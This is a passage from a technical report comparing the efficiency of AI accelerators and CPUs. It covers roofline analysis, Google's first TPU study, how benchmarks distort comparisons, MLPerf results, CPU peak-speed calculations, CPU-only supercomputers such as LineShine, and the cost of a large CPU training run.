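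Neural networks run into this limit too. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip design, breaks down the training time of ResNet-50 on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. Convolutions, the part that matrix units speed up, fell from 41% of the time on the V100 to 31% on the newer A100. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, rose from 40% to 50%. Language models are better suited to AI chips. When BERT, an early language model, ran on the A100, arithmetic was the limit for 73% of the running time.

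Memory is a more serious problem. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) argues that memory access sets a minimum energy per operation, so specialized chips achieve large gains only when main memory is mostly idle. A language model writing for a single user keeps main memory busy, because it does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads. Reading a 16-bit weight takes about 60 to 110 pJ from HBM and 325 pJ from DDR, while the arithmetic takes about 0.15 pJ per operation on a modern chip, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Almost all the energy therefore goes to memory, and the AI chip's advantage shrinks to roughly the three- to fivefold difference between HBM and DDR.

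Serving many users in one batch restores much of the advantage. But the advantage is becoming harder to maintain because computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, speed grows roughly 130-fold in a decade and bandwidth eightfold.

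### The accelerator wall

If specialization works by removing overhead, its gains should run out once little overhead is left. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tested this by separating gains due to better design from gains due to better transistors. They used the datasheets of about 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to model how much a chip should improve from its transistors alone, and attributed any further improvement to design.

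Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that "optimization gains are non-recurring." Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed calculation. Mining ASICs became 510 times faster per unit of area over about four years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. The large gain from design came earlier, when miners switched from general-purpose chips to ASICs. Graphics on GPUs and video decoding on ASICs also showed little or no recent gain from design.

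Neural networks were an exception. Better design had improved the performance of FPGAs running two image-recognition networks up to sixfold within a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being new and expected the gains to level off. They projected that performance would improve by only another factor of 2.1 to 3.4 by the end of transistor scaling, which they placed at 5 nm.

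That end point has proved wrong, since manufacturers have moved on to 3 nm. AI chips have also kept improving. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU causes 3.7 times less carbon emissions per operation than the TPU v5p, which was only 1.2 times better than its predecessor. However, these figures don't separate gains in design from gains in manufacturing, and the argument depends on that distinction. *Defying Moore* challenges the argument more directly, with modelling that suggests a better design at 12 nm could outperform Nvidia's 5 nm H100.

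Dally's two breakdowns partly support both sides. Most of the improvement since 2012 came from number formats and instructions, so design had far more room to improve efficiency than it did in Bitcoin mining. But complex instructions contribute the same factor of 12.5 in both breakdowns. The improvement from the H100 to the B200 came from a smaller number format, a chip twice the size and a slightly better manufacturing process. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more.

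In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) model the eight process nodes after 3 nm and find that matching past gains without design improvements would require at least 78 times the chip area and 117 times the manufacturing cost. They suggest making accelerators somewhat less specialized so that different tasks can share the same circuits.

Such a wall would keep the gap between AI chips and CPUs from widening but would not close it, because CPUs get the one-time gain from specialization only if their designers add the same kinds of circuits.

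## How is chip efficiency compared, and what distorts the comparison?

The measured efficiency gap between a given CPU and a given AI chip can be fivefold or eightyfold, depending on both the metric engineers choose and the test conditions.

The simplest measure is peak speed, the number of operations per second a chip would complete if all its arithmetic circuits worked in every clock cycle. Each of the 65,536 circuits in the first TPU's matrix unit could do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, so its peak speed was 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations per second. Total processing performance, the measure in US export controls, is calculated from peak speed.

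Dividing a chip's speed by its power gives operations per second per watt, which is the same as operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. The result depends on whether the power figure is the chip's rated power or the power it draws when busy. The TPU was rated at 75 watts but drew only 40 when busy, so its peak efficiency was 1.2 trillion operations per joule using rated power and 2.3 trillion using the power it drew.

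A buyer usually cares more about operations per dollar over the chip's life:

operations per dollar = (speed × time in use) / (purchase price + running costs)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, draws 1 kilowatt and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years. It completes about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP and uses about $2,600 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it delivers 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If it runs at 40% of its peak, the figure drops to 1.2 × 10¹⁸. Halving its power consumption would improve the figure by only about 4%, so a chip can be twice as energy-efficient without being nearly twice as cost-effective. Real prices are often secret. Jouppi and colleagues considered total cost of ownership the best measure of cost, but Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so they used performance per watt instead.

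The measures so far count operations, while the last common one counts finished work, such as tokens or training runs per joule or per dollar. It includes the time a chip spends waiting for data, which peak speed leaves out. But each result applies only to the model tested. The first TPU, for example, completed 360,000 inferences per second on one of Google's networks and 4,700 on another.

### The roofline model

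Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to estimate how far below its peak a chip will run. A chip cannot calculate faster than its arithmetic circuits allow, or faster than its memory can supply the data:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of operations a program performs for each byte that moves between the chip and main memory. Attainable speed rises with this number until it levels off at the chip's peak. The point where it levels off is called the ridge point, and it equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth. A program with fewer operations per byte than this cannot reach the chip's peak.

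The imaginary chip from the start of this report, with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and one terabyte per second, has its ridge point at 1,000 operations per byte. A language model writing for one user does two operations for each two-byte weight, or one per byte, and batching raises the number:

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Attainable speed | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10¹² FLOP/s | 0.1% |
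| 100 | 100 | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 100% |

The table leaves out each user's own stored data, which would lower the speeds for larger batches. Doubling the chip's peak speed would not raise the speeds in the first two rows. Williams and colleagues described the same effect in two AMD CPUs that used the same memory channels. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, but a program that did one operation per byte would run no faster on it.

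### Google's TPU study

Jouppi and colleagues compared the first TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google used in the same data centres in 2015. Their six test programs represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of layers like the one in the two-neuron example. Two were LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences such as sentences, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), best known for processing images.

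| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit integers (trillion operations per second) | 2.6 | | 92 |
| Peak speed in floating point (trillion operations per second) | 1.3 | 2.8 | |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Rated power (watts) | 145 | 150 | 75 |
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |

With 8-bit integers, the TPU's peak speed was 35 times the CPU's (92 / 2.6). Per rated watt, the ratio was 68. But the TPU had only two-thirds of the CPU's memory bandwidth, so the roofline model predicts that many programs would run far below the TPU's peak speed.

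The TPU's measured speed was 15 to 30 times the CPU's. These two numbers are different averages of the same results. The lower one is a geometric mean that treats the six programs equally, and the higher one weights them by how much Google used them. The individual results varied much more:

| Program | Uses of each weight per read | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed relative to the CPU |
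|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 41 times |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 18.5 times |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 times |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 times |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86 | 40 times |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 71 times |

Each 8-bit weight is one byte, and each use takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the limit for MLP0 is 34 billion × 200 × 2, or 13.6 trillion operations per second. Memory limited both MLPs and both LSTMs. CNN1 was slow instead because the matrix unit was busy less than half of the time, and even then about half of its circuits had no useful weights. On average, the TPU reached 23% of its peak.

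Its lead over the CPU nevertheless stayed close to the ratio of their peaks, and sometimes exceeded it, because the CPU also ran far below its 8-bit peak. One reason was the limit on response time. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Large batches use a chip better but make users wait longer, so the limit forced the CPU to use batches of 16 instead of 64:

| MLP0 inferences per second | CPU | TPU | TPU relative to CPU |
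|---|---|---|---|
| With the 7-millisecond limit | 5,482 | 225,000 | 41 times |
| With larger batches and no limit | 13,194 | 280,000 | 21 times |

The first ratio is the right one for a search engine. For work that can run overnight, the second is better.

The K80 is an AI chip under Khan and Mann's definition, but on this work it was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU, partly because the same limit kept it at 37% of its best speed on MLP0.

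### From 83 times to 5 times

Jouppi and colleagues reported that the TPU's performance per watt was about 30 to 80 times that of the other two chips. The upper part of the range comes from the comparison with the CPU and excludes the power used by the TPU's host server, whose ordinary CPUs send it instructions. By the weighted average, a server with four TPUs did 58 times as much work as a server with two CPUs. Its rated power was 861 watts, compared with 504 for the CPU server, so it did 58 × 504 / 861, or 34, times as much work per watt. Subtracting the host's 504 watts leaves 357 watts for the TPUs and raises the ratio to about 83. With the geometric mean, the ratio is 17 with the host's power included and 41 without it.

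Google used the higher figures to justify making the chip. That is reasonable for a company that already owns the servers and is deciding what to add to them. A buyer equipping an empty data center has to pay for the servers too, so it should use the lower figures.

The number format matters even more. The TPU used 8-bit integers, but the published CPU results used floating point. Google's engineers had got one of the six programs to run efficiently with 8-bit integers on the CPU, which made it about 3.5 times as fast. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a similar gain on all six would cut the TPU's advantage from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The same correction would cut the whole-server advantage to about 5–10 times.

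The study is also the source of a much larger number, a 200-fold advantage over the CPU, which it projected for a TPU with the K80's faster type of memory. That memory would have given the TPU more than five times the bandwidth. Google estimated the resulting speed with a model that had matched the real TPU to within about 10%. The projected advantage was 69 to 196 times without the host's power and 31 to 86 times with it. If the CPU also gained 3.5-fold by using 8-bit integers, the range with the host's power would fall to about 9 to 25 times.

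The projection still suggests that better memory would have more than doubled the TPU's advantage without any more arithmetic circuits. But it is wrong to quote "200 times" as the measured gap between a TPU and a CPU, because the projected chip did not exist, the power figure omits its host, and the CPU was using a slower number format.

### Untuned baselines

A chip also looks less efficient than it is when its software leaves most of it idle. Williams and colleagues calculated that code without vector instructions and similar techniques could reach at most an eighth of the peak speed of the older AMD CPU in their example. A researcher who compares such code with a carefully written GPU program will find a large gap that comes mostly from the software.

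Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, examined claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. They took 14 programs that suit parallel hardware and ran well-tuned versions on a four-core Intel Core i7 CPU and an Nvidia GTX280 gaming card. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. Some of the results were:

| Program | GPU speed relative to the CPU |
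|---|---|
| Collision detection | 15 times |
| Fluid simulation | 5 times |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9 times |
| Sorting | 0.8 times |
| Physics constraint solver | 0.5 times |

An earlier paper reported a 114-fold GPU advantage for the fluid simulation. The GPU had less than five times the CPU's memory bandwidth and at most nine times its peak arithmetic speed, so by the roofline model a gap that large would require a CPU program running far below the chip's limit. After Lee and colleagues spread the work across all the CPU's cores, used its vector instructions and rearranged the data, memory bandwidth limited both chips and the GPU's advantage shrank to fivefold. Only collision detection showed an advantage greater than the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, and it used a special GPU circuit for looking up textures in images.

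Lee and colleagues all worked at Intel, which had an interest in the result. But their method favoured the GPU in one respect, because they left out the time spent moving data onto the card. The GPU also had twice as many transistors as the CPU.

Their figure of 2.5 is not a good estimate of today's gap, because the GTX280 had no matrix units, most of the 14 programs have little to do with neural networks, and the tests measured speed, not energy. Checking the baseline still matters, though. Jouppi and colleagues found a similarly weak baseline in a 2016 benchmark that showed GPUs running neural networks much faster than CPUs. The benchmark used a four-core CPU not designed for servers, left its vector instructions unused, and set no limit on response time.

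### How much each choice matters

These are the approximate effects of the choices for which a number is available, including two from Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress:

| Choice | Example | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal precision | CPU in floating point, TPU in 8-bit integers | 3.5 times |
| Chip power instead of whole-system power | TPU without its host server | 2.4 times |
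| Limit on response time | MLP0 on the TPU and CPU | 2 times |
| Peak speed instead of delivered speed | First TPU, average of six programs | 4 times |
| Sparsity counted in the peak | Nvidia GPUs | 2 times |
| Newer process node | Nvidia GPUs, 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 times |
| Untuned baseline | Fluid simulation on a CPU | 23 times |

The doubling for sparsity is easy to miss when a published peak already includes it. The first TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations per second does not include it, because Google left out sparsity support to finish the chip sooner. Comparing that figure with a later GPU's sparse peak would therefore double the GPU's apparent progress.

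Comparing chips from different years can distort the result more than the difference in process node suggests, because designers change several things at once. The TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations per second was 33 times that of the K80, which had no fast 8-bit mode. Nvidia's P40, a 16 nm GPU that was not yet available in early 2015, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which cut the TPU's lead in peak speed to about twofold. Both ratios are correct, but the first compares the TPU with what Google could buy when it deployed the chip, while the second is closer to the difference between TPU and GPU designs.

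Utilization also affects energy efficiency, because servers are rarely fully busy and an idle chip still draws power. In a test with CNN0, the TPU at 10% load drew 88% of its full-load power, while the CPU drew 56% of its own. The TPU's advantage in work per joule was therefore more than a third smaller at 10% load than at full load. This problem affects services with little traffic at night, but not training runs that keep their chips busy for weeks.

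The question behind export controls is whether someone without AI chips could use CPUs instead. For such a buyer, most of these corrections narrow the efficiency gap. The buyer would have good reason to tune the CPU code and use the smallest workable number format, and training doesn't require answering a user within milliseconds. The lower end of a published range is therefore often more relevant, at least for work that fits in a single server. None of the comparisons above tested how well thousands of CPUs would work together, which could widen the gap again.

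### What public benchmarks measure

The broadest public comparison covers only peak figures. Reuther and colleagues plot the published peak speed of more than 100 AI processors against their peak power, from chips using less than a watt to systems using several kilowatts. They collect the figures from research papers, the trade press and companies' own benchmarks. Peak figures are good enough for their purpose, which is to sort processors into groups, such as those for cameras, cars or data centres.

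The plotted figures are not good enough for ranking two chips in the same group. The plot mixes single chips, cards and complete systems, as well as different number formats, though it marks each with a colour or symbol. It doesn't show how much of the peak a real program achieves, and Reuther and colleagues deliberately exclude networks of several machines. On such a plot, the first TPU would appear 68 times as efficient as the Haswell CPU, twice the highest ratio that Google measured for whole servers.

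MLPerf is a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. This is a sensible way to handle precision, because a company may use numbers with fewer bits, as AMD (2026) did with a 4-bit format in its June 2026 entries, but if the lower precision makes the model learn more slowly, the extra steps add to the measured time.

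The result is a time for a whole system, so it depends on the number of chips and how well they work together. Koparkar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that, in the November 2026 round, going from 256 to 1,024 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs cut one training time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of 97%. This means that the additional GPUs were nearly as productive as the first 256, not that any of them ran at 97% of peak speed. The test also lasted minutes, while training a leading model takes weeks or months and has to continue through hardware failures.

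A single number cannot show the trade-off in inference between serving many users and answering each one quickly. MLCommons (2026) therefore introduced MLPerf Endpoints, which tests a system at different levels of demand and plots total tokens per second against tokens per second for each user. The graph shows only measured points, connected by steps instead of a smooth line, because a small increase in demand can fill the memory and make performance collapse.

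Nvidia's first results illustrate how much the chosen point matters. Koparkar compared Vera Rubin with its predecessor, the GB300, on Kimi K3, a large open model. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to each user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at the same time | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
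| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per joule | 0.41 | 0.037 |

Vera Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per joule as the GB300, and 28 times as many per GPU. Yet in MLPerf Training it was at most twice as fast per GPU, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a 95% lead in an older inference test. In the first comparison, at 50 tokens per second, the GB300 handled one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin handled 32 and so gained far more from batching. If the required speed had been lower, the GB300 could have handled more requests, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

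In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced an open-source alternative for AI agents that write code. It replays the pattern of real sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published data keep the length and timing of each request but not the user's text or code, which protects users and makes the load realistic. In these sessions, more than 95% of lookups for stored results from earlier steps succeed, so good memory management can save a great deal of arithmetic. Replaying requests does not test the quality of the answers, whereas MLPerf Endpoints checks that agents complete their tasks.

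Benchmarks also lead companies to improve the software being measured. Companies taking part in AgentX have contributed more than 50 improvements to the programs that run models on these chips. In MLPerf Inference, better software alone made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between April and September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu. If nobody does similar work for CPUs, the measured gap grows without any change in the hardware.

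Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter and what equipment to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the April 2026 inference results as only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different systems, models and scenarios. In September, AMD came first on one model with 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's large entries had 288. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reported that Google did not enter its Ironwood TPU in the April round, but Google (2026) published Ironwood training results in November.

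CPUs are the largest omission from MLPerf's results. Nearly every system uses them as hosts, but NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* notes that Intel was the only maker of server processors to submit a result for a CPU working alone. Its Xeon was also the only server CPU submitted on its own in September. MLPerf therefore has very few results for comparing AI chips with ordinary processors, though it has many for comparing AI chips with each other.

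## How large is the gap between current AI chips and current CPUs?

At the same precision, leading AI chips have about 5 to 40 times the peak speed of a leading server CPU with matrix units. The AI chips' peak 4-bit speed is 800 to 2,500 times the same CPU's peak 32-bit speed. The gaps per watt and per dollar are smaller because AI chips draw more power and cost more.

MLPerf has too few CPU results to calculate these ratios, and Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips excludes CPUs. The comparison below therefore uses manufacturers' specifications and some arithmetic.

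### Calculating a CPU's peak speed

Makers of AI chips publish a peak speed for each number format. For a CPU, we can calculate it:

peak speed = cores × operations per cycle per core × clock speed

Intel (2025) lists the Xeon 6980P with 128 cores, a rated power of 500 watts, a base clock of 2.0 GHz (2 billion cycles per second) and a maximum of 3.2 GHz with all cores busy. Each core has two vector units, and each unit works on 512 bits at a time, or sixteen 32-bit numbers. Each unit does a multiplication and an addition on every number, so a core does 2 × 16 × 2 = 64 operations per cycle.

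Each core also has a matrix unit, which Intel calls AMX. With 16-bit numbers, one AMX instruction multiplies a 16-by-32 block by a 32-by-16 block, which takes 2 × 16 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 operations. The unit can finish one instruction every 16 cycles, or 1,024 operations per cycle. With 8-bit integers it does twice as many.

| Xeon 6980P | Operations per cycle per core | Peak at 2.0 GHz (trillion per second) | Peak at 3.2 GHz (trillion per second) |
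|---|---|---|---|
| Vector units, 32-bit | 64 | 16 | 26 |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 1,024 | 262 | 419 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit | 2,048 | 524 | 839 |

Heavy matrix work produces a lot of heat, so the chip may not sustain 3.2 GHz. The ratios below therefore use 2.0 GHz. At 3.2 GHz, they would all be about 38% smaller.

Moving from 32-bit vector units to 16-bit matrix units makes the Xeon 16 times as fast. The 16-bit format accounts for a factor of two and the matrix units for a factor of eight. AI chips gained about as much from the same step. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts their speedup at about 8 times on average and 15 times for Nvidia's H100.

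AMD's EPYC 9965 has 192 cores, more than the Xeon, but no matrix units. At 32 bits, each core's vector units also do 64 operations per cycle, so the chip reaches 28 trillion operations per second at its base clock of 2.25 GHz. Using 16-bit numbers raises this to at most 55 trillion. The AMD chip is therefore faster than the Xeon at 32 bits but only about a fifth as fast at 16 bits.

Matrix units are becoming common in CPUs. *SMEPilot* (2026), a paper on running language models on Arm-based CPUs, lists them in Apple's M4, recent phone chips from MediaTek and Qualcomm, and newer versions of the Kunpeng 920 server CPU. The LX2, a Chinese server CPU, combines them with HBM. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) says the LX2 has 304 cores and a 16-bit peak of 241 trillion operations per second, close to the Xeon's.

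### The chips side by side

The table compares these three CPUs with three AI chips: Nvidia's B300, its newer Rubin and AMD's MI455X. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second and exclude any speedup from sparsity.

| | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit | Memory bandwidth | Rated power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 75 | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W | almost 5 times a top CPU's |
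| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 | 17,500 | 4,000 | 130 | 19.2 TB/s | | |
| AMD MI455X | 40,300 | 20,100 | 5,000 | 315 | 23.3 TB/s | | |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | | 524 | 262 | 16 | 0.84 TB/s | 500 W | $13,955 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | | up to 111 | up to 55 | 28 | 0.58 TB/s | 500 W | $11,988 |
| LX2 | | 960 | 241 | 121 | 4 TB/s | 690 W | |

The B300 figures come mainly from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the Rubin figures from NVIDIA and the MI455X figures from AMD. AMD also lists prices for its own CPU and Intel's. The datasheets for the two newest AI chips don't give the power or price of a single chip. The CPUs have no 4-bit peak because they have to process 4-bit numbers in a larger format.

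Dividing the AI chips' speeds by the Xeon's gives these ratios:

| AI chip's format and CPU's format | B300 | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit and 32-bit | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| 16-bit and 16-bit | 9 | 15 | 19 |
| 8-bit and 8-bit | 9 | 33 | 38 |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 26 | 67 | 77 |
| 16-bit and 32-bit, no CPU matrix units | 137 | 244 | 305 |
| 4-bit and 32-bit, no CPU matrix units | 820 | 2,100 | 2,500 |

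Comparing these six chips can give ratios across almost all of Khan and Mann's range of tens to thousands. A ratio near ten is right for the B300 at equal precision but too low for the 2026 chips at 8 bits, because Nvidia and AMD have devoted much of the new hardware to low-precision formats. Rubin, for example, is 1.8 times as fast as the B300 at 16 bits but 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits.

The ratios in the hundreds and thousands all apply only when the CPU does its work without matrix units. That is a fair basis for comparison with CPUs that lack them, but not with a Xeon, which has them. Comparing an AI chip's 4-bit speed with a CPU's 8-bit speed is reasonable for models that work well at 4 bits, because the AI chip can use its 4-bit circuits while the CPU has to do the same work at its 8-bit speed. For these models, the gap between Rubin and the Xeon is about 67-fold.

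Comparing chips in exactly the same number format can also mislead. NVIDIA has almost removed 8-bit integer arithmetic from the B300 in favour of 8-bit floating point. Its figures for an eight-chip system imply that each chip peaks at about 190 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so the Xeon is nearly three times as fast in that format. At 64 bits, which scientists use for physical simulations, the LX2 reaches 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 1.25 trillion for the B300.

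### Per watt and per dollar

The B300's rated power is 2.4 times the Xeon's, so its 16-bit lead falls from 8.6 times per chip to 3.6 times per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300 with two other top CPUs from 2025 and find that it draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power.

They also estimate that it costs almost five times as much as those CPUs. If the same ratio holds for the Xeon 6980P, the lead per dollar is small:

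| B300 compared with Xeon 6980P | Per chip | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit and 16-bit | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit and 8-bit | 26 | 11 | 5 |

The last column is the least certain. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the B300's price from the price of eight-chip systems, and chip prices depend on demand as well as manufacturing cost. The CPU price covers only the processor, but a buyer replacing one B300 with nine Xeons also has to pay for several servers, their memory and the network between them.

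The table doesn't give Rubin's power per chip, but NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the data centre's other power use. AMD modelled a rack of 192 EPYC 9965 CPUs drawing 144 kilowatts, or 750 watts per CPU, including memory and power losses. If a Xeon also needs 750 watts, Rubin does about 4.6 times as much 16-bit work per watt as the Xeon and 10 times as much 8-bit work. The comparison probably favours the CPU slightly, because AMD's figure covers only the rack and not the building's cooling.

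### Writing an answer on a CPU

When a language model generates text for a single user, memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. The B300 has 9.5 times the Xeon's bandwidth, and Rubin has 23 times. Thanks to its HBM, the LX2 has half the B300's bandwidth.

Dividing bandwidth by the size of a model's weights gives an upper limit on writing speed. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits:

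| | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 | 16 |
| Xeon 6980P | 24 |
| EPYC 9996 | 47 |
| B300 | 229 |
| Rubin | 549 |

The EPYC 9996 is AMD's new 256-core CPU, expected in the last quarter of 2026 according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. Its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is nearly three times that of the EPYC 9965, while its list price is only about a quarter higher. The LX2 isn't in the table because its 32 gigabytes of HBM cannot hold the whole model, so it would have to keep some weights in slower memory.

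Even the slowest of these limits is faster than most people read, so one person can use a fairly large model on a CPU. Methods that shrink a model or skip some of its weights make this easier. But a company serving thousands of people can batch their requests on AI chips, and then the larger gap in arithmetic applies.

### Supercomputers without AI chips

Training depends more on arithmetic, and there is a real CPU training run to examine. In 2024 a group of Japanese universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 CPUs of the Fugaku supercomputer. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 200 times less than the estimate for Llama 3 70B.

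Fugaku's CPU has no matrix units. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the peak speeds of Fugaku and of China's newer Sunway machine, which also runs without separate AI chips. LineShine, the Shenzhen supercomputer that uses the LX2, is much faster:

| | CPUs | 16-bit peak per CPU (trillion per second) | 16-bit peak of the machine (FLOP/s) |
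|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 158,976 | 13 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| New Sunway | 102,400 | 55 | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| LineShine | about 45,000 | 241 | 11 × 10¹⁸ |

LineShine's designers put matrix units inside the CPU partly to avoid moving data between CPUs and GPUs, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). In June 2026, the machine took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

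The ranking uses a benchmark with 64-bit numbers, so it says little about AI. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) also has results for a mixed-precision version, which lets a machine do most of the work with smaller numbers. El Capitan, the American runner-up, uses AMD chips that combine a CPU and a GPU:

| | LineShine | El Capitan | El Capitan's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 times |
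| 64-bit speed per watt (billion FLOP/s) | 52 | 61 | 1.2 times |
| Mixed-precision speed (FLOP/s) | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 16.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 times |
| Mixed-precision speed per watt (billion FLOP/s) | 188 | 563 | 3 times |

The last row assumes that each machine draws the same power in both tests. The threefold lead was measured on whole machines, and it is close to the B300's 3.6-fold lead per watt over the Xeon, according to the datasheets. El Capitan's chips are older than the B300, so a machine full of B300s would probably do better. Harold, a graphics industry analyst, concluded in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* that China reached first place "with scale, not AI efficiency".

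LineShine has also trained AI models. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* reports a training speed of 1.54 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 40,960 CPUs, or 38 trillion FLOP/s per CPU. That is 16% of the LX2's 16-bit peak, or 31% of its 32-bit peak if the training used 32-bit numbers. Better software might raise this speed. Dongarra reports that new code for the attention step ran almost 14 times as fast on the LX2 as the best earlier code, which suggests that CPU software for AI can be very poorly tuned.

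For a Chinese buyer, the alternative to a CPU may be a Chinese AI chip rather than a B300. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes work on LineShine and on a second Chinese supercomputer, which has eight accelerators in each node. The case for specialization is weak between the LX2 and this accelerator, because the accelerator's 16-bit peak of 470 trillion operations per second is only about twice the LX2's, and the LX2 has more than twice the accelerator's memory bandwidth.

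### A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) using 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times the estimate for Llama 3 70B. The hardware must then deliver an average of 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Epoch AI put the utilization of AI chips in training at 20% to 70%, and Dongarra reports that some calculations on LineShine use more than 40% of the matrix units' capacity. The example assumes 40% utilization for every chip. One B300 at 16 bits then delivers 0.4 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the developer needs 1.16 × 10¹⁹ / (9 × 10¹⁴), or about 12,900 B300s.

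| | Chips | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, 16-bit | 12,900 | 24 MW | about $0.9 billion |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 7,200 | 18 MW | |
| Xeon 6980P, 16-bit with matrix units | 110,000 | 83 MW | $1.5 billion |
| EPYC 9965, 16-bit without matrix units | 523,000 | 392 MW | $6.3 billion |
| Xeon 6980P, 32-bit without matrix units | 1.8 million | 1,300 MW | $25 billion |

The power figures, which include the rest of the system, are 1.9 kilowatts per B300 (SemiAnalysis' estimate), 2.5 per Rubin and 0.75 per CPU. The B300's price is assumed to be five times the Xeon's.

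The developer could also rent the B300s. SemiAnalysis puts the rate at $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, so 100 days would cost $70 million to $93 million. The price of the Xeons, spread over three years, comes to $141 million for 100 days, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $20 million. The CPUs therefore cost about twice as much, not counting servers, memory and a network for 110,000 processors.

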